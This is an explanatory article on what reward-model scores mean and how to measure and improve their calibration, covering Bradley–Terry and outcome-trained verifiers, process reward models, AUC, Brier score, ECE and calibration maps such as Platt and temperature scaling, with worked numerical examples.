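# Reward-model calibration and the choice of a reward model on held-out dev tasks

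## What does a reward model's score mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a task and an AI system's output and returns a number for how good the output is. Developers build reward models because the quality they care about is often slow or expensive to check directly. For example, a person may have to read an essay or write tests for a patch. A reward model that scores correctness is usually called a *verifier*. The system that produces the outputs, here a large language model, is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A *candidate* is one complete output of the policy for a task, such as an answer to a maths problem, a patch or an agent's full run.

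Scores have two main uses. In *best-of-N*, the policy produces N candidates for the same task, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the candidate with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm samples candidates, scores them, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring candidates more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy.

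Both uses need only a number, but its meaning depends on how the reward model learned to produce it. Two reward models can give the same candidate a score of 0.9, with each score referring to a quite different event.

### Scores from comparisons

One common recipe starts with people (or another AI system) looking at two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from match results, turns such picks into scores:

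P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over pairs of preferred and rejected responses, where r is the reward model's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that the network is typically a language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

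The probability in the formula describes annotators' choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Every answer has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to that utility and picks the answer with the larger total, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 0.8 means that four in five annotators drawn at random would pick A.

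Take r(A) = 2.1 and r(B) = 0.7. The difference is 1.4, the preference probability is sigmoid(1.4) = 0.80, and if annotators did prefer A the pair contributes −ln 0.80 = 0.22 to the loss. Now add any constant c to both scores:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the difference between any two scores, the predicted probability that one answer is preferred, or the loss. The constant can be different for every prompt, so no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can determine it.

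Applying a sigmoid to a single answer's score does not give a probability of anything. A's score of 2.1 gives 0.89, but subtracting 5 from every score on that prompt gives sigmoid(−2.9) = 0.05, and both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well. The scale of the scores is not arbitrary in this way, because doubling them would raise the preference probability from 0.80 to 0.94, which the data can contradict. A trained network does have some constant for each prompt, and the constants may happen to track difficulty, but nothing in the loss makes them do so. Comparing answers across prompts, an option that Sun and colleagues favour, would tie the constants together and leave a single one free for the whole scale.

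An answer can also be preferred without being right. If A and B are both wrong and A is better written, annotators will pick A and training will raise its score. Best-of-N sampling can then pick what Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call the "least bad" candidate. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. They instead let annotators reject every answer on offer and define the score of rejection as zero, which fixes the constant that pairwise comparisons leave undetermined. An answer's score is then the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means the answer is acceptable. With a tuned threshold on these scores, false acceptances fell by 70%. The scores are more meaningful, but they still measure acceptance by a person, which can differ from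 correctness for a hard proof or a long patch.

### Scores from outcome labels

When a task has an answer key or a test suite, a developer can skip the comparisons and give each candidate an *outcome label*, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A classifier then learns to predict this label. A sigmoid keeps its score between 0 and 1, and the loss for one candidate is −log(score) if it succeeded and −log(1 − score) if it failed. For a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 on a success and 2.30 on a failure. Among candidates that the classifier cannot tell apart, the average loss is lowest when the score equals the share that succeeded. This is a reason to read the score as a probability of success, and it doesn't apply to a Bradley–Terry score.

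How well a classifier's score estimates the probability that a solution is correct depends on the training data and on how well the classifier learned from them. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains its classifiers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so even a perfect fit would give probabilities suited to a set of solutions of which half are wrong. The paper also shows a solution to a school maths problem that overlooks the word "each" and counts the price of one streaming service instead of two. The classifier scored it 0.999. One hand-picked case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct solution.

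The meaning of a reward model's score depends on the training loss as much as on the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces much of the confusion about outcome-trained reward models to a small set of papers that trained on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A model trained this way learns to score right answers above wrong ones, but adding the same constant to all its scores would not change the loss.

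A generative reward model gets its number from a language model's own vocabulary. Asked whether a candidate is correct, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the score comes from the probabilities of YES and NO. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, a reward model for software-engineering agents, use

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

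If YES has probability 0.63 and NO has 0.07, the score is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" without dividing by the total, which here gives 0.63. After training on such verdicts, nearly all the probability should fall on the two words, making the two scores nearly equal, but with an untrained judge they can differ greatly.

Generative models can also write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues sample 32 such checks and average the resulting probabilities; on the streaming problem the average was 0.0015. Generative models can compare answers too. In the kind of model that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the prompt contains two answers and the score is the log-probability of the token "A" as the verdict. This is a preference score, although it also comes from token probabilities.

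### Scores for unfinished work

A *process reward model* scores a solution step by step, before the end is in sight. The name covers two different quantities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) takes the score to be the probability that the current step is correct, and notes in passing that other work means the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) belongs to that other work and writes the target as

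q_t = P(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

People can label single steps as right or wrong, but they can't determine q_t by reading an attempt. Developers estimate it by having a language model finish the attempt several times and taking the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three of five continuations do, so the estimate is 0.6. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.22, because it uses only five continuations.

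Small choices in labelling change what a reward model's score means. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran eight continuations from each step and tried two kinds of label. The soft label is the share that succeeded, and the hard label is 1 if *any* succeeded and 0 otherwise. If each continuation from a step has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding, the soft label averages 0.125, while the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − 0.875^8 = 0.66. A reward model would therefore score the same step 0.125 if it fitted the soft labels perfectly and 0.66 if it fitted the hard labels perfectly.

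The same paper has the clearest evidence that the two meanings of "process reward" differ in practice. It compares reward models trained on 860,000 continuation-labelled samples with others trained on 264,000 samples that humans labelled step by step. On best-of-8 selection over seven maths benchmarks, the models trained on continuation labels averaged 65.9%, against 64.9% for those trained on human labels. A plain majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the models trained on human labels scored 56.5 against 40.1 on F1, a measure of accuracy that here balances erroneous and error-free solutions. The one-point difference in selection is too small to support a conclusion, but the ProcessBench gap is large enough to do so, and it favours the smaller, human-labelled dataset.

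To compare whole solutions, a developer must combine each one's step scores into a single number. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes the minimum, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues take the product. Four steps at 0.9 each give 0.90 by the minimum and 0.66 by the product. Under the step-correctness reading, the product can at best be the probability that the solution contains no error. A solution that corrects an error in its second step and reaches the right final answer still deserves a low score on this reading. Lee and colleagues found that process reward models do often fail to reward long solutions of this kind.

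### Three events

Most of the confusion about scores goes away once the event has a name.

| Event | Where the label comes from | Usual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| This candidate is correct | Answer key, test suite or human check of a finished candidate | Classifier; generative model with a YES/NO verdict |
| This unfinished attempt will end correctly | Share of continuations that succeed | Process reward model in the success-probability sense |
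| This answer will be preferred to that one | A choice between two answers | Bradley–Terry model; generative model with an A/B verdict |

The other use of process reward models is to score step correctness, which is best thought of as the event in the top row applied to a single step.

In the top row, "correct" means correct according to the label. Shum and colleagues point out that unit tests from real code repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. Even a score that perfectly predicts such a label only predicts whether the tests pass.

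The event in the middle row depends on the policy that will finish the attempt. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) therefore define the success probability relative to a particular language model. A strong model may correctly finish a partial solution that a weak one would get wrong. A process reward model's only inputs are the problem and the steps so far, so its single score cannot be right for both models.

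### Calibration and discrimination

Once the event is fixed, a score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the candidates scored 0.7, 70% succeed. As a formula, for every value p that the score takes,

P(success | score = p) = p

Shum and colleagues give the typical failure, a score of 0.9 on candidates of which only 60% are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to score successes above failures, whatever the scale. The usual measure is the AUC, for "area under the curve":

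AUC = P(random success scores above random failure) + ½ · P(the two tie)

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what coin flips would achieve.

Suppose a reward model scores ten candidates 0.8, of which eight succeed, and another ten 0.2, of which two succeed. The model is calibrated because each score equals the success rate of the candidates that received it. Of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, the success scores higher in 64 and ties in 32. Ties count half, so the AUC is (64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80. If the scores were 0.99 and 0.90 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the order and the AUC would be the same, but the model would no longer be calibrated, since only 20% of the candidates scored 0.90 would succeed. If all twenty candidates scored 0.5, the model would be calibrated, because ten of them succeed, but the AUC would be 0.50 and the scores would be useless for choosing between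 candidates.

Measuring either property requires labelled tasks that the reward model was not trained on. *Training tasks* are used to set the model's weights. Developers use a separate *dev* (development) *set* to compare reward models and to fit any function that converts raw scores into probabilities. They use a third group, the *test set*, only for the final report. The data must be split by task because candidates for the same task share its content. A reward model trained on a problem may identify the right answer without being able to judge the work. Park and colleagues accordingly gather their calibration data from a validation set of questions.

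Researchers can easily end up using the same tasks for both development and testing. Shum and colleagues compared mixtures of training data by their results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and reported their headline improvement on the same 500 issues. They therefore measured that improvement on tasks that had already guided their choices.

### When order is enough

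Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. If one candidate scores 0.9 and another 0.7, squaring both scores (to 0.81 and 0.49) or adding 40 to both leaves the same winner. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model for picking answers has to recover true quality only up to an order-preserving transformation, and Park and colleagues likewise say that ranking does not require calibration. Bradley–Terry scores are fixed only up to an additive constant for each prompt, but this doesn't affect the choice because all N candidates answer the same prompt.

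In reinforcement learning, the size of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order, because the size enters the update to the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's likely outputs scores that are too close together.

Decisions about a single candidate, or comparisons between tasks, require an absolute probability. A rule such as "submit the patch only if the score is above 0.8" applies one threshold to every task. If scores are shifted by a different constant for each prompt, that threshold will be strict on some tasks and lax on others. Abstaining also requires an absolute probability, because the system should answer "I don't know" when even its best candidate will probably fail.

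An overconfident reward model can lead a system to sample too few attempts. Park and colleagues give log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up, as the number of attempts that suffices for at least one success with probability C, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. For C = 0.95 and p = 0.5, that is 4.3, so five attempts. If the 0.5 came from an overconfident process reward model and the true chance is 0.2, the system needs fourteen attempts. Its five attempts contain a success only 67% of the time, and the reward model must still identify it.

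## Which measurements show whether scores track true outcomes?

Some metrics depend only on the order of a reward model's scores and others on their values, so two metrics can disagree completely about which of two reward models is better. Take a policy that produces five candidates for each of two tasks. On the easy task four of the five are correct, and on the hard task only one is. The *base rate*, meaning the share of the policy's candidates that succeed, is therefore 0.5. Two reward models, Scorer X and Scorer Y, score all ten candidates:

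| | Easy task (4 of 5 correct) | Hard task (1 of 5 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer X | 0.8 for every candidate | 0.2 for every candidate |
| Scorer Y | 0.95 if correct, 0.90 if wrong | 0.95 if correct, 0.90 if wrong |

Scorer X gives each candidate its task's success rate, so right and wrong candidates for the same task get the same score. Scorer Y ranks every right candidate above every wrong one, but it gives the wrong ones 0.90.

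### Counting pairs

The simplest check is to take a success and a failure on the same task and see which has the higher score.

pairwise accuracy = (same-task pairs in which the success scores higher) / (all same-task pairs of a success and a failure)

Each task in the example has four such pairs. Scorer Y ranks all eight correctly. Scorer X ties all eight, so its pairwise accuracy is 0 if ties count as errors and 0.5 if they count as half correct. Preference data suits this metric because it already comes in such pairs.

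Pooled AUC also counts pairs from different tasks, and it treats each tie as half a win. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. Scorer Y ranks the correct candidate higher in all 25, for an AUC of 1. Scorer X ranks the correct one higher in 16, ties 8 and ranks the incorrect one higher in 1, for an AUC of (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Despite this fairly high AUC, X doesn't help choose a candidate. Best-of-5 with X is a random pick, which succeeds 80% of the time on the easy task and 20% on the hard one, or 50% on average. Best-of-5 with Y succeeds on both tasks.

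Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula that explains X's 0.80:

pooled AUC = λ · (AUC over same-task pairs) + (1 − λ) · (AUC over different-task pairs)

λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task. For Scorer X, the pooled AUC is 8/25 × 0.5 + 17/25 × 16/17 = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Any score that depends on the task alone ties every same-task pair, so its within-task AUC is exactly 0.5, even when its pooled AUC is high.

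In practice λ is tiny. If each of M tasks has the same number of candidates, λ is at most 1/M, and it is lower when some tasks are easier than others. On a dev set of 100 such tasks, at least 99% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC compare candidates from different tasks, which best-of-N never does. With only one candidate per task, λ is zero and the pooled AUC contains no within-task information.

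The difference between pooled AUC and AUC over attempts at the same question can be large on real data. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined certainty measures from a language model's token-level outputs. On average, 99.05% of all correct–incorrect pairs compared attempts at different questions. One measure, the logit gap, had a pooled AUC of 0.799 but only 0.583 over attempts at the same question. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts after four tokens whether an attempt will succeed. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but its AUC within problems was 0.496, which is chance level. On another public collection of 192,000 outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of problem difficulty that used nothing from the attempt's text reached a pooled AUC of 0.873.

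Pooling an easy benchmark with a hard one has the same effect, so *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUC as a headline figure.

Scores can still track outcomes after controlling for difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores. The models' stated confidence reached an AUC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models, and the better of two estimators that draw on past attempts reached 0.79. This is a looser control than comparing attempts at the same question, because questions with the same difficulty score can still differ in other ways.

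Even within-task AUC doesn't directly measure best-of-N success, which depends only on the top-ranked candidate. If one of five candidates is correct and a reward model ranks it second, the correct candidate outranks three of the four wrong ones. The within-task AUC is therefore 0.75, but best-of-5 selects a wrong candidate.

### Squared error and log loss

The Brier score uses the values of the scores. For n candidates with scores s and outcome labels y (1 for success, 0 for failure),

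Brier = (1/n) · Σ (s − y)²

Scorer X is off by 0.2 on eight labels and by 0.8 on two, so its Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Scorer Y is off by 0.05 on five and by 0.90 on five, so its Brier score is 0.406. A model that scored every candidate 0.5 would get 0.25, which is better than Y's score even though Y selects perfectly.

To see why, group the candidates by score. Let w be a group's share of all candidates, s its score, p its success rate and p̄ the base rate. The Brier score then splits exactly:

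Brier = calibration error − resolution + p̄(1 − p̄)

calibration error = Σ w(s − p)²

resolution = Σ w(p − p̄)²

Resolution is high when the scores sort candidates into groups with very different success rates. The last term, p̄(1 − p̄), is the same for every reward model tested on the same candidates. Scorer X has a calibration error of 0, a resolution of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Scorer Y has a calibration error of 0.406 and a resolution of 0.25, the highest possible at this base rate. Its Brier score is 0.406 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.406, all of which comes from calibration error.

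Log loss averages the training loss of outcome-trained classifiers (−ln s for a success, −ln(1 − s) for a failure) over held-out candidates. It is 0.50 for Scorer X, 1.18 for Scorer Y and 0.69 for a constant 0.5. The ranking matches the Brier score's here, but log loss has no upper limit. A success with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum before averaging, while a candidate can add at most 1 to the Brier score's sum. A few confident mistakes can therefore account for most of the log loss on a dev set.

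Both metrics are *strictly proper scoring rules*, which means that a model gets the best expected result by stating the true probability, and only by stating it. Suppose a candidate succeeds with probability p and the model states c. The expected squared error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change p(1 − p), so its expected error is lowest when c = p, which makes (c − p)² zero. When p = 0.2, reporting 0.2 gives an expected error of 0.16, while hedging at 0.5 gives 0.25.

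Many reasonable-looking error measures, such as the absolute error |c − y|, lack this property. When p = 0.2, a score of 0.2 has an expected absolute error of 0.32, while a score of 0 has only 0.20. A model trained on absolute error would therefore learn to push its scores toward 0 or 1. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, cite strict propriety as a reason for training their verifier on log loss, and they evaluate it by its Brier score and best-of-N accuracy.

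### Scores in bins

A Brier score of 0.16 doesn't reveal whether a model is badly calibrated or whether its scores are calibrated but uninformative. The expected calibration error, or ECE, isolates calibration. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the mean score in each bin with the success rate there:

ECE = Σ (share of candidates in the bin) · |mean score in the bin − success rate in the bin|

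Scorer X has an ECE of 0 because its two scores equal the success rates of the candidates that received them. If each bin includes its lower edge, all of Scorer Y's scores fall in the top bin, where the mean score is 0.925 and the success rate is 0.5, so its ECE is 0.425.

That figure depends on the bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses bins that include their upper edges instead of their lower edges. A score of 0.90 then falls in the bin below, and Scorer Y's ECE becomes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. Twenty bins that include their lower edges also give 0.475. Two ECE values are comparable only if they use the same bins, and small dev sets add sampling error.

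A *reliability diagram* plots the same quantities, with mean score on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. Scorer X has two points on the diagonal, at 0.2 and 0.8. With ten bins, scorer Y has a single point at (0.925, 0.5), which hides the fact that it scores correct candidates higher than incorrect ones. With twenty bins, it has two points, at (0.90, 0) and (0.95, 1). The diagram should also show how many candidates each bin holds, because a point far from the diagonal may represent just three candidates. Kim and colleagues plot the candidates that best-of-64 selects, whose calibration can differ from that of all candidates.

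The *average calibration error* gives every non-empty bin equal weight:

average calibration error = (1 / number of non-empty bins) · Σ |mean score in the bin − success rate in the bin|

The average calibration error equals the ECE for both scorers, but the two differ when most scores fall into one bin. Park and colleagues recalibrated a process reward model for Llama-3.2-1B, a small policy that solves 0.4% of a set of competition maths problems in one attempt. After recalibration, the ECE on that set was 0.004, but the average calibration error was 0.131. Almost any model that scores nearly everything close to zero would have a tiny ECE on such a policy. Weighting the bins equally reveals errors among the few higher scores, but it also adds noise from sparsely filled bins.

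The choice between ECE and average calibration error can reverse a comparison. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tested a standard process reward model and a variant called BetaPRM on the visual reasoning benchmark MMStar. The standard model had the slightly lower ECE, 0.270 against 0.276, a difference well within the variation between training runs. BetaPRM had the lower average calibration error, 0.190 against 0.216.

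Overestimates are often the costly kind of mistake, and the *positive Brier score* counts only those:

positive Brier = (1/n) · Σ [max(s − y, 0)]²

Park and colleagues also tested R1-Qwen-7B, another policy, on the same competition problems. Before recalibration, the Brier score was 0.414 and the positive Brier score was 0.402, so about 97% of the squared error came from overestimation.

Each of their labels, like those of Qiao and colleagues, is the share of continuations that succeed. The positive Brier score needs such labels. With labels of 0 and 1, every failure scored above zero counts as an overestimate, so even the calibrated Scorer X gets 0.08.

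The type of label also changes the ordinary Brier score, so Brier scores from the two kinds of label are not comparable. If a step leads to success half the time, a perfect reward-model score of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25 against one outcome, but 0.25 / 16, or about 0.016, against the share of successes in 16 continuations.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

A model that predicts the base rate for every candidate has an ECE of zero on the data used to compute that rate. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about classifiers that ignore their input, and *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) describes the same constant prediction as having zero resolution. So ECE is not a strictly proper scoring rule, because an uninformative model can score as well as one that reports each candidate's true probability.

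On a finite dev set, a model that outputs the true probabilities can even have a higher ECE than one that gives every candidate the same score. Suppose ten candidates have true success probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, ..., 0.95, and a model outputs exactly these values. With ten bins, each candidate has its own bin. The label is 0 or 1, so for a candidate with true probability p, the expected gap between score and label is 2p(1 − p). Averaged over the ten candidates, this gives an expected ECE of 0.335. A model that always outputs 0.5 puts all ten candidates in one bin, where successes and failures mostly offset each other, and its expected ECE is about 0.10.

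The Brier score correctly ranks the honest model above the constant one, with expected scores of 0.168 and 0.25 (lower is better). *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents a similar case in which honest reporting gives an ECE of at least one third, while the constant's ECE shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

More data per bin would help the honest model here, but no number of candidates would lift the constant's AUC above 0.5. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a model can't lower its expected error by misreporting if the metric is a squared version of the binned error and the choice of bins does not depend on the outcomes. However, if each bin's share times its gap is squared before summing, the honest model and the constant in the example both have an expected error of 0.017. The squared metric doesn't distinguish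 between them, so a developer still needs a separate measure of discrimination.

### What a calibration map can repair

A *calibration map* is a function, fitted on labelled data, that turns raw scores into probabilities. For Scorer Y, a map that sends 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 removes all the error on these ten candidates. The map keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC and the best-of-5 result stay perfect.

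No such function exists for Scorer X. X gives all five candidates on a task the same score, so any function of the score alone leaves them tied, whatever values it assigns to 0.8 and 0.2, and best-of-5 remains a random pick. A developer could add other information about each candidate, but that would amount to building a new reward model.

| | Scorer X | Scorer Y | Scorer Y after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
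| Pairwise accuracy (ties count half) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Within-task AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.406 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Average calibration error | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Positive Brier score | 0.08 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Best-of-5 success | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros in the last column are better than we should expect on other data, because the same ten labels were used to fit and test the map. One success on a new task with a mapped score of 0 would make the log loss infinite.

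A developer who compared raw Brier scores, log losses or ECEs would choose Scorer X and gain nothing from best-of-5. If the developer plans to fit a map anyway, the fair comparison is between Brier scores after each model has its own map, where Scorer Y is better, with 0 against 0.16 for X. Scorer X is still useful for deciding when to submit an answer. A system that submits only when X's score exceeds 0.5 would attempt the easy task, skip the hard one and be right 80% of the time. Y's raw scores would exceed 0.5 for every candidate.

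### An agent that learned the base rate

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows how much of an improvement in calibration can come from the base rate alone. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, acting in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step it chose an action and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Reinforcement learning rewarded confidence close to the outcome. Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, all built on the Brier score, and a control that rewarded the agent for stating its confidence in the right format but not for accuracy.

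The calibration gains look large. Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Neither changed by more than 0.01 in the control.

Before training, however, the agent's mean confidence was 0.475, while only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, so failures must have run for many more steps than successes. The difference between mean confidence and the share of steps in successful attempts is 0.418, nearly all of the original ECE. Training lowered mean confidence to between 0.082 and 0.163, and Hathidara attributes much of the fall in both metrics to the agent learning the base rate.

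Always stating the average success rate p gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). The step success rate ranged from 0.046 to 0.057 across the agents, so this constant would score 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. In the first three steps of each attempt, where the success rate was 0.201, the constant would score 0.161. The trained agents did better there, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157, but they scored 0.229 before training, so stating the constant would have achieved roughly three quarters or more of their improvement.

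Learning a constant can't improve AUC, so a rise in AUC is better evidence that the agent learned something else. Over the first three steps, pooled AUC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks would fail. Within-task AUC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, and no version of the reward met the criterion for improvement Hathidara had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 tasks per agent had both a success and a failure, and the before-and-after comparisons used 7 to 13 tasks with mixed results for both agents. This evidence is too thin to rule out a modest within-task gain.

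In TextWorld, a second text environment, the paired comparison did show a within-task gain of 0.070 over the first three steps. Hathidara could not determine whether the gain came from the accuracy reward or from the agent stating its confidence more consistently.

Scores for unfinished work are harder to evaluate because successful attempts tend to be shorter, so a step's position alone helps predict the outcome. Hathidara tested a baseline that used only position, giving earlier steps higher scores. Its AUC pooled over all steps was 0.817 on the untrained agent's attempts, compared with 0.740 for the agent's own confidence, and it also beat every trained agent. Comparing steps at the same position in attempts at the same task removes the baseline's advantage, and none of the four rewards produced a clear gain on that measure either.

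### Metrics and their blind spots

| Metric | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | How often does a success outscore a failure on the same task? | Calibration; results depend on the treatment of ties |
| Pooled AUC | How often does a random success outscore a random failure from any task? | High values can come from task difficulty alone |
| Within-task AUC | Can the scores separate successes from failures on one task? | Calibration; tasks where all candidates succeed or all fail; whether the top candidate is right |
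| Brier score | How far are the scores from the outcomes? | Mixes calibration with resolution; a good selector on the wrong scale does badly |
| Resolution | How different are the success rates of candidates with different scores? | Task difficulty counts as much as candidate quality; calibration |
| Log loss | How much probability did the scores give to what happened? | A few confident mistakes can dominate |
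| ECE | How far are scores from success rates, on average over candidates? | Discrimination; a constant at the base rate gets zero; depends on the bins |
| Reliability diagram | Where on the scale are scores too high or too low? | Discrimination within a bin and within a task |
| Average calibration error | How far are scores from success rates, with every bin weighted equally? | Discrimination; sparsely filled bins count as much as full ones |
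| Positive Brier score | How large are the overestimates? | Underestimates; with 0/1 labels, calibrated scores are penalized too |

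## How is a raw score turned into a probability of success?

A developer fits a calibration map f on dev-set candidates with known outcomes. Each candidate has a raw score r and a label y, and f should map r to the success rate of candidates with that score. With unlimited labels, the developer could measure that rate directly. A real dev set has only a few candidates near any given score, so every method assumes something about the shape of f. Stronger assumptions require fewer labels but cause larger errors when they are wrong.

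### Platt scaling

John Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, worked on a classifier whose raw output, like a reward model's, is an unbounded number with no probability attached. His map has two parameters:

f(r) = sigmoid(a·r + b)

The slope a stretches the scale and b shifts it. With a = 2 and b = −1, a score of 1.2 becomes 2 × 1.2 − 1 = 1.4, and sigmoid(1.4) gives a probability of 0.80. Scores of 0.5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.27.

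To fit the map, the developer picks the a and b with the lowest average log loss on the dev set. This is logistic regression with the raw score as its only input. At the minimum, two sums over the dev set are zero:

Σ (f(r) − y) = 0 and Σ r · (f(r) − y) = 0

The left equation makes the average mapped probability equal the dev set's success rate. The right equation then removes any linear trend in the errors, such as probabilities that are too high for high scores and too low for low ones.

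The sigmoid shape is exactly right if the scores of successes and of failures each follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If failures average 0, successes average 1, both variances are 0.5 and half the candidates succeed, the correct parameters are a = 2 and b = −1. In other cases the sigmoid is an approximation, sometimes a poor one. For example, if a reward model scores some polished but wrong answers as highly as correct ones, the success rate might level off at 0.7 however high the score goes, while a rising sigmoid continues towards 1.

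Fitting fails when the dev scores separate successes from failures perfectly, as Scorer Y's did by giving every correct candidate 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90. A steeper slope then always lowers the loss, so the slope a grows without limit and the map approaches a jump from 0 to 1. Platt's remedy was to replace the labels 1 and 0 with (S + 1)/(S + 2) and 1/(F + 2), where S and F are the numbers of successes and failures. With five of each, Scorer Y's targets become 6/7 and 1/7, and the map sends 0.95 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.14. If a later candidate with a score of 0.90 succeeds, its log loss is 1.95 instead of infinity.

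### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T:

f(z) = sigmoid(z / T)

Temperature scaling divides z, the score on the log-odds scale, by a temperature T and converts the result back to a probability. If the reward model outputs a probability s, then z = ln(s / (1 − s)). A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Similarly, 0.1 becomes 0.25. Temperatures above 1 move probabilities towards 0.5, and those below 1 move them away from it.

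The method became standard after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that large image classifiers were much more confident than they were accurate, while a small network of an older design was close to calibrated. Fitting a single temperature by minimizing log loss on held-out data removed most of the calibration error and usually worked better than fitting more flexible maps.

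Temperature scaling can't correct a constant bias. A z of 0 gives 0.5 at every temperature, and any score above 0.5 stays above it. For scorer Y, the temperature with the lowest log loss on its ten candidates is about 9, which turns 0.95 into 0.58 and 0.90 into 0.56. The ECE drops from 0.425 to 0.07, but every wrong candidate still has a stated chance of success above one half. Platt scaling can correct the bias with its constant term, b.

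### Histogram binning

*Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) uses a method that assumes almost nothing about the shape of the relationship between score and probability of success. The developer sorts the dev candidates by score, divides them into bins and assigns each bin its success rate. If 21 of the 30 candidates in a bin succeeded, every future score in that range is converted to a probability of 0.70.

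The estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.08. When the success rate is near one half, a standard error of 0.05 requires 100 candidates per bin, or 1,000 for ten bins. These counts assume independent outcomes, but several candidates for the same task usually provide less information than the same number from different tasks.

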